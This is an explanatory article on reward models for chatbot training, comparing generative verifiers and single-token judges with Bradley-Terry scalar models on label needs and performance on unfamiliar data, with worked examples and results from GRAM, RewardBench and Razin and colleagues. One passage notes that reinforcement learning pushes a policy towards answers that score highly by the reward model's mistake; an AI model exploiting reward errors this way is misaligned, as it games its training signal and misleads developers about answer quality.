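# Generative Verifiers and Bradley-Terry Reward Models: Label Needs and Performance on Unfamiliar Data

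## The two kinds of reward model and the two claims about them

A reward model is a neural network that scores or ranks answers to a prompt. Developers use reward models mostly to train chatbots. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers have people compare two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the mark make up a preference pair. From many such pairs, a reward model learns to predict which answer people will pick, and developers then use its predictions in place of human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an algorithm adjusts a language model (the policy) so that its answers earn higher scores. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes this method as a necessary but opaque tool behind ChatGPT and Claude. In best-of-n sampling, a simpler method, the policy writes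 n answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

The preference pairs are expensive. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* that Meta used a million of them for the reward model behind its Llama 2 chatbot. The finished reward model also has to work on prompts and answers that no annotator saw, because most of the policy's prompts and answers will be new.

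Most reward models are scalar, meaning they output one number per answer. Developers usually train them with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. A generative reward model outputs its judgment as ordinary text, such as "A" or "Yes", sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Papers since 2024 claim that generative reward models need fewer labels than scalar ones and perform better on data unlike their training data.

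### Two outputs from one pretrained network

Both kinds of reward model usually start as a pretrained language model. The model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers that encodes the text up to that point. The last layer, the language-modelling head, converts this vector into one raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Pretraining on a very large body of text sets the weights of every layer.

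To build a scalar reward model, developers replace the language-modelling head with a linear layer that has a single output. The network reads the prompt x and one answer y, and the new layer turns the final vector into a score r(x, y). This layer has only a few thousand weights in a network of perhaps eight billion, but they start out random, so the score is noise before training.

The Bradley-Terry model supplies the training target. It gives each competitor a strength and derives the chance of a win from the difference in strength:

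P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss for one preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs.

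The Bradley-Terry formula comes from a setting with far more data per competitor than reward modeling has. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with chatbot arenas, where people vote between competing chatbots. In the arena data it cites, 130 models had played more than 1.7 million matches, over 26,000 each on average. An answer in a preference dataset is typically compared only once. A single comparison is not enough to estimate a separate strength for each answer, so the network has to compute the score from the text, which means it can also score answers that were never compared. The formula also relies on the fairly strong assumptions that every answer has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution.

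The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. It also describes the scalar explanation as underdetermined outside the coverage of the data. Many different scoring functions fit the training pairs equally well but disagree elsewhere.

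A generative reward model keeps the language-modelling head. In the simplest version, a single-token judge, the input holds an instruction, the prompt and both answers. The instruction that Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, give as an example asks for "A" if the first response is better and "B" if the second is. The next token is the verdict, and training raises the probability of the correct letter. If z_A and z_B are the logits of the two letters, and the softmax runs over those two only, then

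P(A) = exp(z_A) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B)] = σ(z_A − z_B)

and the loss when the first answer is better is −log σ(z_A − z_B). This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a gap between logits where the gap between scores used to be. Wang and colleagues carry the identity one step further. They train with label smoothing, which gives the wrong letter a small share ε of the target probability, and show that the loss becomes the Bradley-Terry term plus ε(z_A − z_B), a penalty on overconfident gaps.

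### One pair through both models

In an invented example, the prompt asks for the boiling point of water at sea level in Fahrenheit. The first answer is "212 degrees". The second is "Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level", which is the Celsius figure. The annotator marks the first as better.

The scalar model runs once on the prompt with the first answer and outputs 1.2, then once on the prompt with the second answer and outputs 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the preference probability is σ(0.8), about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the second answer, the loss would have been about 1.17.

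The single-token judge runs once on a text that contains both answers. Suppose it gives the letter A a logit of 15.3 and the letter B a logit of 14.5. The gap is again 0.8, so the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37, as before. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap also has the same size in both models (1 − 0.69, or 0.31). So the loss function can't explain any difference in performance between them.

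The two models do differ in their input and in which weights produce the number. The scalar model scores each answer separately, so it can compare 212 with 100 only through their scores. The judge takes both answers as input and can compare them directly. The scalar model's last step uses new weights that have to be learned from the preference pairs. The judge's last step uses the language-modelling head's weights for the tokens "A" and "B", which pretraining has already fitted to text where people answer questions with letters. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) attribute the label cost of scalar classifiers to their leaving this head unused, which they say makes training "expensive and labor-intensive".

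A judge that reads both answers together may favour whichever comes first, so the *GRAM* recipe runs it a second time with the answers swapped and averages the two probabilities. If the first answer got 0.69 in the first run and 0.61 in the swapped run, its final figure would be 0.65. A scalar model doesn't need the second run, because swapping the answers only flips the sign of the difference between their scores. It also needs fewer runs to compare a group. Eight answers take eight runs of a scalar model, while judging every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 runs with both orders. Pairwise verdicts can also form a loop, which scalar scores cannot. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *RRC* that a judge can put answer one above answer two, two above three, and three above one.

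A generative reward model can also take answers one at a time. The generative verifiers of Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, do this for problems with a right answer: the input ends with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability of the next token,

r(x, y) = P("Yes" | x, y, question)

Training raises the probability of "Yes" after correct solutions and of "No" after incorrect ones, so each label marks a single solution as right or wrong, and solutions don't need to be paired. The natural comparison is with a discriminative verifier, a scalar classifier trained on the same labels with binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification. A probability of "Yes" can also be interpreted on its own, with 0.9 indicating fairly high confidence that the solution is correct, whereas a Bradley-Terry score of 1.2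 is meaningful only in its difference from another score.

Either form can become a reasoning judge, which writes an assessment before its verdict token. The verdict then depends on which assessment the model samples, and researchers often sample many assessments and average the results.

### What "fewer labels" means

Data efficiency is a statement about how many labels a method needs to reach a stated accuracy. To compare two methods, fix the accuracy a, find the number of labels each method needs to get there, and take the ratio:

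advantage at a = N_scalar(a) / N_generative(a)

A ratio of 10 means the generative model reaches accuracy a with a tenth of the labels the Bradley-Terry model needs. The ratio applies only to that accuracy, which is easy to forget when a paper's abstract gives a single figure.

In an invented example, the scalar model's error rate after n preference pairs is 2n^(−0.2) and the generative model's is 0.4n^(−0.05). The generative model's error starts low, as one might expect of a model that can give sensible verdicts before any training, and then falls slowly. The scalar model's error stays at chance until about a thousand pairs and then falls faster.

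| Target accuracy | Pairs, scalar model | Pairs, generative model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 13,000 | about 315 | 42 |
| 75% | about 33,000 | about 12,000 | 2.7 |
| 80% | about 100,000 | about 1,050,000 | 0.1 |

The curves cross near 46,000 pairs, at an accuracy of roughly 77%. A researcher who stopped at 70% could correctly report that the generative model needs 1/42 as many pairs as the Bradley-Terry model, but at 80% it needs ten times as many. Real curves may not cross, but we can't rule out a crossing from the ratio at a single target accuracy.

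Le Scao and Rush (2021) made a careful measurement of this kind before the current argument, in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* They fine-tuned one small pretrained model, RoBERTa-large, for text classification in two ways, with a new classifier layer and with a prompt that the model completes with a word. They trained at many dataset sizes, 1,892 runs in all, and measured how many more training examples the classifier layer needed than the prompt to reach the same accuracy, averaged over the range of accuracies that both reached. The difference was about 3,500 examples on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and about 750 on a set of yes-or-no questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the difference was −424, meaning the classifier layer needed fewer examples.

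Reward model papers rarely go to that much trouble. Their label claims run as follows.

Ye and colleagues attach critiques (written assessments by another language model) to each answer that a scalar model reads, and estimate that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. With critiques from one mid-strength model, training on 5,000 pairs gave the same accuracy as training on about 90,000 pairs without critiques. When they added critiques from that same model to larger training sets, the advantage disappeared at around 200,000 pairs, so here too the proportional saving in pairs shrinks as the target accuracy rises. In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues adapted a generative reward model to judging summaries with 3,000 labelled pairs and reached 75.6% accuracy, against 77.8% for a model trained on the full 92,000. They conclude that their method can "substantially reduce the need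 for preference data labeling". Khalifa and colleagues trained a generative verifier on 8,000 right-or-wrong labels for individual steps of maths solutions, about 1% of the 712,000 used for the discriminative verifier, and they report that the generative verifier did better on several benchmarks.

Each of these counts omits some inputs. The critiques came from other models, some of them much stronger. The *GRAM* model had already trained on general-purpose preference data before it got the 3,000 labelled pairs, and the general data its developers drew on included some summaries. Whether such inputs should count as labels depends partly on which resource is scarce. If it is human annotation, a critique from a model uses almost none of it.

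### Four ways for test data to differ from training data

In-distribution test data come from the same source as the training data and are typically a portion that the researchers held back. Out-of-distribution data come from any other source, which covers at least four situations that may be largely unrelated.

*reWordBench* (2025) is a benchmark that changes the wording of existing test items while keeping the question the same. It applies 28 transformations (the count is from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025)), including paraphrases and the kind of noise that real users produce. Reward models consistently lost a good deal of accuracy, and many did worse than chance on the more adversarial transformations.

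Unfamiliar data can differ from the training data in difficulty or subject. Zhang and colleagues train verifiers on grade-school maths and test them on competition problems. Khalifa and colleagues train on maths and test on physics and programming.

The answers can come from different models. A reward model trained on one chatbot's output may have learned that chatbot's habits, and some of what it learned about quality may really be about style. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes this "response shift" from "prompt shift", where the questions change. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) made the same distinction and measured both accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

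Finally, optimization can change the answers. During reinforcement learning, the policy moves towards whatever scores highly, including answers that score highly by mistake. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* also classifies this as response shift, but it seems different enough to keep separate, because training pushes the policy towards the reward model's errors, while a new chatbot's answers have no particular connection to them.

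One could add a fifth, a change in what the user wants; on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, scalar models lead.

Distance from the training data is also a matter of degree. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports an experiment with four public preference datasets. The researchers trained a linear scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each, left the underlying language model unchanged, and tested all four layers on data from one of the sources, UltraFeedback. How well a training set covered the comparisons in the test set helped explain the accuracy, but the model also needed large gaps between the scores of good and bad answers.

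### RewardBench

Most of the evidence about unfamiliar data comes from one benchmark, RewardBench. Lambert and colleagues built it from 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model scores both answers and is correct if it gives the chosen one the higher score, so random guessing gets 50%.

The items fall into four categories. Chat (358 items) pairs conversational answers where one is clearly better. Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and answers that are almost right, many of them from a set that other researchers designed to fool language models acting as judges. Safety (740) tests whether a reward model favours refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that contain alarming words. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and reference solutions to maths problems with wrong ones. In the maths items,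 a human wrote the correct solution and a language model wrote the wrong one, so a reward model could in principle get them right by recognising the author. Lambert and colleagues also include a fifth category of older preference test sets at half weight, but many later papers leave it out.

The design is attractive because most chosen answers are better for a reason one can check, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected answer. On earlier test sets, annotators disagreed so often that reward models could reach only 60 to 70% accuracy, which makes it hard to tell good ones apart.

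Lambert and colleagues describe the contents of RewardBench as "challenging, structured and out-of-distribution queries", and later papers use it as an out-of-distribution test. They usually train on a general preference dataset and hold back part of it as the in-distribution test. *GRAM* follows this pattern, with 1,000 held-back items from its training source. This is reasonable if the training source differs from RewardBench, but some popular training sets overlap with it. For a model trained on chat data, RewardBench also changes the subjects and the answer-writers at once and adds some deliberately deceptive wording, so the average score doesn't show which change hurt accuracy. It contains no answers from a policy under optimization. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses mostly unseen prompts from real users and requires models to pick the best of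 four answers, so guessing gets 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench.

Most of the evidence for the claim about unfamiliar data comes from RewardBench. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) report that their generative models have accuracy comparable to Bradley-Terry models in distribution, "while significantly outperforming them on out-of-distribution tasks (between 10-45%)". In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues found that the scalar model did better on held-back data and the generative model did better on RewardBench. They take this as support for the view that language models "can generalize better for reward modeling". For judging correctness, Khalifa and colleagues report that their generative verifier beat discriminative verifiers trained on the full set of maths labels by 8% on a set of hard science questions and by 4.5% on programming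 problems.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A generative reward model can rank above a scalar one on a leaderboard for reasons other than its design. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, compares its own generative reward model with four scalar models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which other groups trained on different data. This comparison is a fair way to choose a model to use, but measuring the effect of the design requires models that match in at least five ways.

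The first thing to hold constant when comparing the two designs is the base model, because Malik and colleagues found that it changes what a reward model can do, even within one model family. Researchers may be tempted to vary it because each design works better with some base models than others. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the scalar models start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers tried the same model for their generative reward model without success, and switched to a 49-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason before responding.

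The labels should match too, in number and in kind.

Teacher data are harder to equalise between the two kinds of model. Many reasoning judges learn from assessments written by a stronger model (the teacher), which contain information that an A-or-B label does not. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used assessments from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to train a much smaller verifier in their maths experiments. A scalar baseline trained without such assessments lacks the teacher's information as well as the ability to write.

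The two kinds of model can also differ in whether they receive both answers at once. A pairwise judge might beat a scalar model because it receives both, in which case a classifier given both answers would do as well without generating text. Mahan and colleagues include one such classifier, PairRM, among their baselines. Generative verifiers that take one answer at a time, as scalar models do, also remove this difference.

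The last condition is the number of votes per judgment. Zhang and colleagues average a reasoning judge's score over 32 sampled assessments by default, and Mahan and colleagues take a majority vote over 32. Repeating a scalar model gains nothing, since it gives the same score each time. In Mahan and colleagues' general-assistant experiment, voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench. This is arguably a legitimate strength of generative models, which can use extra computation to improve accuracy where scalar models can't. But someone with a fixed amount of computation might prefer to use it on a larger scalar model, and comparing 32 votes with one run leaves out that option.

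## Judging with a single output token

A single-token judge writes no reasoning and needs no teacher model. If it beats a scalar model trained on the same pairs, its advantage can't come from extra information in written text. In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues ran this comparison at two model sizes. Their results are the main evidence that changing the output from a scalar to a token helps on unfamiliar data, even without reasoning.

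### The same pairs with two outputs

Wang and colleagues trained a single-token judge and a scalar model with the Bradley-Terry loss from each of two open Meta models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both kinds of model were trained for one pass over a 400,000-pair subset of Unified-Feedback, a large public collection of preference data, with the same learning rate and batch size. These baselines skip the stage of training on unlabelled answers that the full *GRAM* recipe adds. The in-distribution test was 1,000 held-back items. The out-of-distribution tests were RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, a set of pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

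| Model | Held-back data | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 8B scalar, regularized | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| 8B single-token judge | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| 3B scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| 3B scalar, regularized | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| 3B single-token judge | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

The judge leads on RewardBench by about 6 points at both sizes, a gap far too large to be sampling noise on 3,000 items. The scalar model's lead on held-back data is less certain. With 1,000 items, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the scalar model's 2.5-point lead at 8B could be partly luck, although it also leads by 3.0 points at 3B. On HHH-Alignment, the judge leads by 4.3 points at 8B but by only 1.1 at 3B, where the scalar model is better on the harmlessness items (79.8 against 75.5).

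The regularized scalar model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus the ordinary text-prediction loss, which discourages the network from drifting away from what it learned in pretraining. At 8B this closes 3.3 points of the 5.9-point gap on RewardBench and most of the gap on HHH-Alignment. It also gives the best held-back accuracy of any 8B model in the comparison, including the full *GRAM* model at 70.4. So a scalar model with a different training loss can achieve more than half of the apparent advantage of a generative output. But at 3B the same regularization made the scalar model worse on all three tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that its effect depends on the model, which is fair, though the conclusion rests on only two models.

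### Label smoothing and the Bradley-Terry loss

Label smoothing is the *GRAM* recipe's own form of regularization, and the algebra behind it is short. Write d for the logit gap z_A − z_B, and suppose the first answer is better. The plain loss is −log σ(d). Label smoothing moves a share ε of the target probability to "B":

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

The sigmoid has the property that σ(−d) = e⁻ᵈ σ(d), so log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d. Substituting this gives

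loss = −log σ(d) + εd

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second is a penalty that grows with the gap d. The slope of the smoothed loss with respect to d is σ(d) − 1 + ε, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues chose, this happens at a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence. The smoothed loss is 0.33 at that gap and rises to 0.51 at a gap of 5. The plain loss always falls as the gap grows, so training keeps increasing the judge's confidence even on pairs that an annotator labelled carelessly.

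The derivation also holds when d is the difference between scalar rewards, r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected), instead of a gap between logits. This gives a smoothed loss for a scalar model, with the same penalty and target confidence. Wang and colleagues correctly present the identity as a link between the two kinds of model, but because it applies to both, it can't be an argument for the generative kind. Their baselines don't include a scalar model with label smoothing.

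The measured effect is also modest. On the 3B judge, smoothing over the two verdict letters raised held-back accuracy from 65.3 to 66.7 and RewardBench accuracy from 78.8 to 80.2. Both gains are 1.4 points, so the improvement looks general rather than specific to unfamiliar data. There is weak evidence of a trade-off in choosing ε. For the full 8B recipe, held-back accuracy peaked at 71.9 with ε near 0.01, while RewardBench accuracy peaked at 85.1 with ε at 0.1. The plain judges in the table above had their 6-point lead without any smoothing.

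### Does the scalar model overfit?

Wang and colleagues attribute the lead to the difficulty of the training task. They argue that the Bradley-Terry loss gives a strong training signal, and that a capable language model will overfit if it only has to map one answer to one number. The judge instead has to process an instruction and two answers in a single sequence. They call these inputs "much noisier samples" and suggest that the harder task pushes the model to generalize.

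Overfitting here must mean that the scalar model learns patterns in Unified-Feedback that hold throughout that collection and fail elsewhere. Memorizing the training pairs wouldn't explain the results, because a model that memorizes does badly on held-out pairs from the same source, which is where the scalar model does best. One pass over 400,000 pairs also leaves little opportunity to memorize any of them.

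If overfitting explains the gap, restraining the scalar model should help on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. Regularization helped at 8B and hurt at 3B. Freezing the base network's features and training only a small part on top raised the 8B score from 74.1 to 74.9 and lowered the 3B score from 72.8 to 70.5. The 3B model trails its judge by as much as the 8B model does, and neither restraint narrowed that gap. Overfitting may explain part of the gap at 8B, but it is hard to see how it could explain most of it.

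A direct test would give the scalar model the same harder input as the judge, with the instruction and both answers in one sequence, and keep the scalar model's linear output layer. None of the *GRAM* baselines does this.

### Reading both answers together

The output layers themselves are less different than they look. The logit for "A" is the inner product of the final vector h with a row of weights U_A in the language-modelling head, and likewise for "B". The gap that decides the verdict is therefore

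z_A − z_B = ⟨U_A − U_B, h⟩

which is a linear layer with one output, the same thing a scalar model has, except that its weights start from pretrained values.

In the *GRAM* comparison, four things change at once: the starting weights, the instruction in the input, the second answer and the extra run with the answers swapped. The table can't separate their effects.

The second answer probably matters. Suppose two programs are identical except that a loop ends at n in one and at n − 1 in the other. The judge can find the line where they differ and focus on it, while the scalar model has to check each program from top to bottom and score both accurately enough to get the difference right.

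An older comparison is consistent with this. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained two candidate stand-ins for human annotators from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same mixture of open preference datasets. One was a Bradley-Terry model, and the other was a pairwise judge that answers "A" or "B". They randomized the order of the answers during the judge's training so that it would not learn to favour a position. Averaged over the four RewardBench categories, the judge scored 87.1 and the Bradley-Terry model 84.7. The table shows the judge's lead in points by category, next to the leads from *GRAM*.

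| Comparison | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 8B | −1.1 | +0.7 | +1.9 | +8.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8B | +7.9 | +5.8 | +4.7 | +5.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, 3B | +1.3 | +7.2 | +5.6 | +10.0 |

In Dong and colleagues' results, nearly all of the lead comes from Reasoning, the code and maths category, where seeing both answers should help most. It is also where a judge could most easily rely on a shortcut, since human-written and machine-written maths solutions are easier to tell apart side by side. The 3B models also have their largest gap in Reasoning, but the largest gap for the 8B models from *GRAM* is in Chat, which side-by-side comparison of code can't explain.

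The training data mattered more than the type of output. Dong and colleagues' scalar model was built on a slightly older base model, but on RewardBench it beat the 8B judge from *GRAM* by almost 5 points and the *GRAM* scalar model by more than 10.

Dong and colleagues also tested the untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a zero-shot judge. It averaged 70.7, with 73.5 on Reasoning. The 8B scalar model from *GRAM*, trained on 400,000 labelled pairs, scored 67.4 on Reasoning, and the trained judge scored 72.4. The base models and prompts differ, so small differences in score mean little. Still, these results suggest a second reason for the judge's lead. It starts with a usable ability to compare answers and may keep it, whereas the scalar model has to learn to score answers from the training pairs. If it learns little about code and maths from those pairs, it has no earlier judging ability to rely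 on.

A judge that compares two answers does not directly give a score for a single answer, which reinforcement learning needs. The *GRAM* judge produces one by comparing each answer with a reference, which is the policy's most likely answer to the prompt. The score is the probability that the judge prefers the answer to the reference. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues trained a 3B scalar model and a 3B generative model on the same labelled pairs. The generative model was clearly better at ranking pairs, but most of its lead disappeared when its probabilities were used as rewards. They attribute this to the conversion from comparisons to scores. Their training data included human-written rationales, which let the generative model reason before its verdict, so the ranking result is not evidence about single-token judges, but the loss in conversion is a concern for any judge that compares two answers.

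### How one update moves the score of another answer

An experiment can isolate the effect of the output layer only if both kinds of model read one answer at a time. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes such an experiment, almost as a side result. The paper is mainly about a different way of getting a reward from a language model, but its theory covers all the versions and explains much about how reward models generalize.

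The theory asks what happens to the score of an answer the model has never seen when training takes one step on a single preference pair. Razin and colleagues simplify by holding the network's hidden vectors fixed and updating only the output weights. For a scalar model with weights u, the score of an answer is ⟨u, h⟩. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss moves u in the direction h(chosen) − h(rejected), so the score of the unseen answer changes by

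Δr = η · g · ⟨h(unseen), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩

where η is the learning rate and g = σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The score goes up if the unseen answer's vector is more aligned with the chosen answer than with the rejected one.

The boiling-point pair can illustrate this with invented vectors of two numbers instead of several thousand. The chosen answer, "212 degrees", has the vector (1.0, 0.2), and the rejected Celsius answer has (0.2, 1.0), so the difference is (0.8, −0.8). An unseen answer, "two hundred and twelve", has the vector (0.9, 0.3), because the network learned in pretraining that it means nearly the same as "212". Its inner product with the difference is 0.48, so with g = 0.31 and a learning rate of 0.1, its score rises by about 0.015. The score of an unseen "one hundred", with the vector (0.3, 0.9), falls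 by the same amount, although neither unseen answer shares a word with the answer it resembles.

So a linear head generalizes as well as the hidden vectors allow. If the base model places correct and incorrect answers in different directions, a few pairs can teach the head which direction corresponds to correct answers. If it doesn't, the head can't learn to tell them apart.

### Rewards from an answer's own probability

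The reward that Razin and colleagues set out to explain comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A chatbot trained this way can also score answers, using how much more likely it has become to write them:

r(x, y) = β · ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. This implicit reward depends on the probabilities that the language-modelling head assigns to the tokens of the answer itself. A generative verifier also uses this head, but it reads the answer as input and then assigns a probability to a separate verdict word such as "Yes".

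The difference matters a lot when the wording changes. Suppose a prompt asks for agreement or disagreement in one word, and before training the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "no" 0.2, "certainly" 0.2 and "nope" 0.1. A training pair prefers "yes" to "no", and one step raises the logit of "yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by 0.1. The logits of "certainly" and "nope" don't change, but "yes" gains more probability than "no" loses, so the other two words become slightly less likely. Their log-probabilities each fall by about 0.03, so the implicit reward still doesn't favor "certainly" over "nope".

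Razin and colleagues prove that this continues for as long as training runs. They assume fixed hidden vectors, one-token answers and a training set that both models can fit. The implicit reward then has exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of answers that never appeared in training, however good the hidden vectors are. The linear head converges to the direction that separates the training pairs with the widest margin, so it correctly ranks every new pair that this direction ranks correctly.

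Longer answers can do worse than 50%. In that case the change in reward is a sum over every token of the unseen answer matched with every token of the training answers. Each match has a weight, which multiplies the alignment of the hidden vectors at those two positions:

weight = [1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − P(unseen token in the training context) − P(training token in the unseen context) + overlap of the two next-token distributions

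If the tokens are the same, the weight is positive. If they differ but each would fit in the other's place, as synonyms do, the two subtracted probabilities are large and the weight is likely to be negative. Rewarding one phrasing can therefore make another phrasing of the same thought less likely, because raising the probability of one leaves less for the other.

Razin and colleagues tested this on four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts were statements, the chosen answers agreed with them ("In my view, the answer is yes") and the rejected answers disagreed. Both reward types got 100% accuracy on the original answers. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the linear head still got 100%, but the implicit reward got about 2%, so it almost always ranked the rejected answer higher. The researchers trained all the weights, which is some evidence that the result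 doesn't depend entirely on the fixed-vector assumption. The test is artificial, with only four chosen and four rejected phrasings to learn from, and the effect is much smaller on realistic data.

Razin and colleagues show that a model can learn to recognize good answers through an implicit reward without learning to write them. Other researchers had suggested that implicit rewards are weak because the model has to learn both. An implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin δ while the probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is 2.7, which turns a one-in-a-billion chance into less than three in a billion. Razin and colleagues confirmed this on a puzzle that is easy to check but hard to solve, finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward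 recognized valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the linear head, but the same model wrote no valid routes.

The weakness of implicit rewards also shows up in publicly released models. On *RMGAP*, the scalar reward model from the Tulu 3 family was more accurate than the DPO-trained chatbot built on the same 8B base model, and it ranked answers more consistently when the prompt was paraphrased. This is good evidence for training a separate reward model, but it has no bearing on generative verifiers, which use the output layer in a different way than implicit rewards do.

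### A linear head against a "Yes" token

In their appendices, Razin and colleagues extend the analysis to a judge that reads one answer and puts a probability on "Yes". The change in its score for an unseen answer is again a weighted sum of two alignments, one with the chosen answer's vector and one with the rejected answer's. The answers' tokens matter only through these vectors, because the output tokens are "Yes" and "No" whatever the answer's wording. As in the scalar model, the coefficient on the chosen answer is never negative. The coefficient on the rejected answer is usually negative but, unlike in the scalar model, can be positive. Such a judge should therefore handle rewording about as well as a linear head, and in the agreement experiment it did, with perfect accuracy on the paraphrases.

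Razin and colleagues then trained all three reward types on realistic data, using six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat preferences, or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which pairs correct and incorrect maths solutions. Each test set had 200 items. They also used GPT-4.1 to reword or translate the UltraFeedback test answers while keeping the content the same. They describe the "Yes" judge's results as analogous to the linear head's. Their tables compare each of these two only with the implicit reward, but the accuracies can be compared directly because the data, base models and tests are the same.

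| Trained on | Tested on | Linear head | "Yes" judge | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held back | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| | Paraphrased answers | 68.7 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| | French answers | 64.5 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
| | Spanish answers | 66.2 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| | RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 78.6 | 83.0 |
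| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held back | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| | RewardBench maths | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| | UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| | Paraphrased answers | 46.7 | 53.0 | 43.3 |
| | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 64.5 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the linear head scores 3.8 points higher than the "Yes" judge on held-out data, but the two are about level elsewhere, averaging 66.5 and 66.6 on the three reworded test sets and 62.1 and 61.6 on the maths and code sets. After training on maths, the linear head is 7 points ahead on RewardBench maths, which Razin and colleagues count as a change of wording within the same subject. The "Yes" judge is 4 to 7 points ahead on every test outside maths. On chat, however, it scores only 54% and the linear head 49%, where guessing would score 50%, so the judge learned or retained very little about chat, and the linear head learned nothing about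 it from maths problems.

The implicit reward does surprisingly well on code, and on RewardBench maths after chat training. Razin and colleagues do not settle why. The maths result may come from how RewardBench was built, since the implicit reward's lead over the linear head disappears on RewardMATH, another maths benchmark. A reward that follows surface wording would likely be good at telling RewardBench's human-written solutions from its machine-written ones.

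These results don't support the idea that a verdict token in itself generalizes better than a linear head. Any large head start from the pretrained weights behind "Yes" and "No" should show most clearly with only 1,000 or 2,000 pairs, but on chat the judge did worse than the linear head in distribution and no better under rewording. The only support for the idea is the judge's small lead outside maths, which fits the suggestion that a judge keeps some of its original ability when the training data are narrow.

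This result is weak evidence. With 200 test items, differences of 3 or 4 points are within sampling error, even when averaged over six models, because all six were tested on the same items. The "Yes" judge was also trained with a different loss, which treats each answer as right or wrong and never compares the two. That loss may work poorly on chat data, where the rejected answer is often good and only slightly worse than the other one. This alone could explain the 3.8-point difference.

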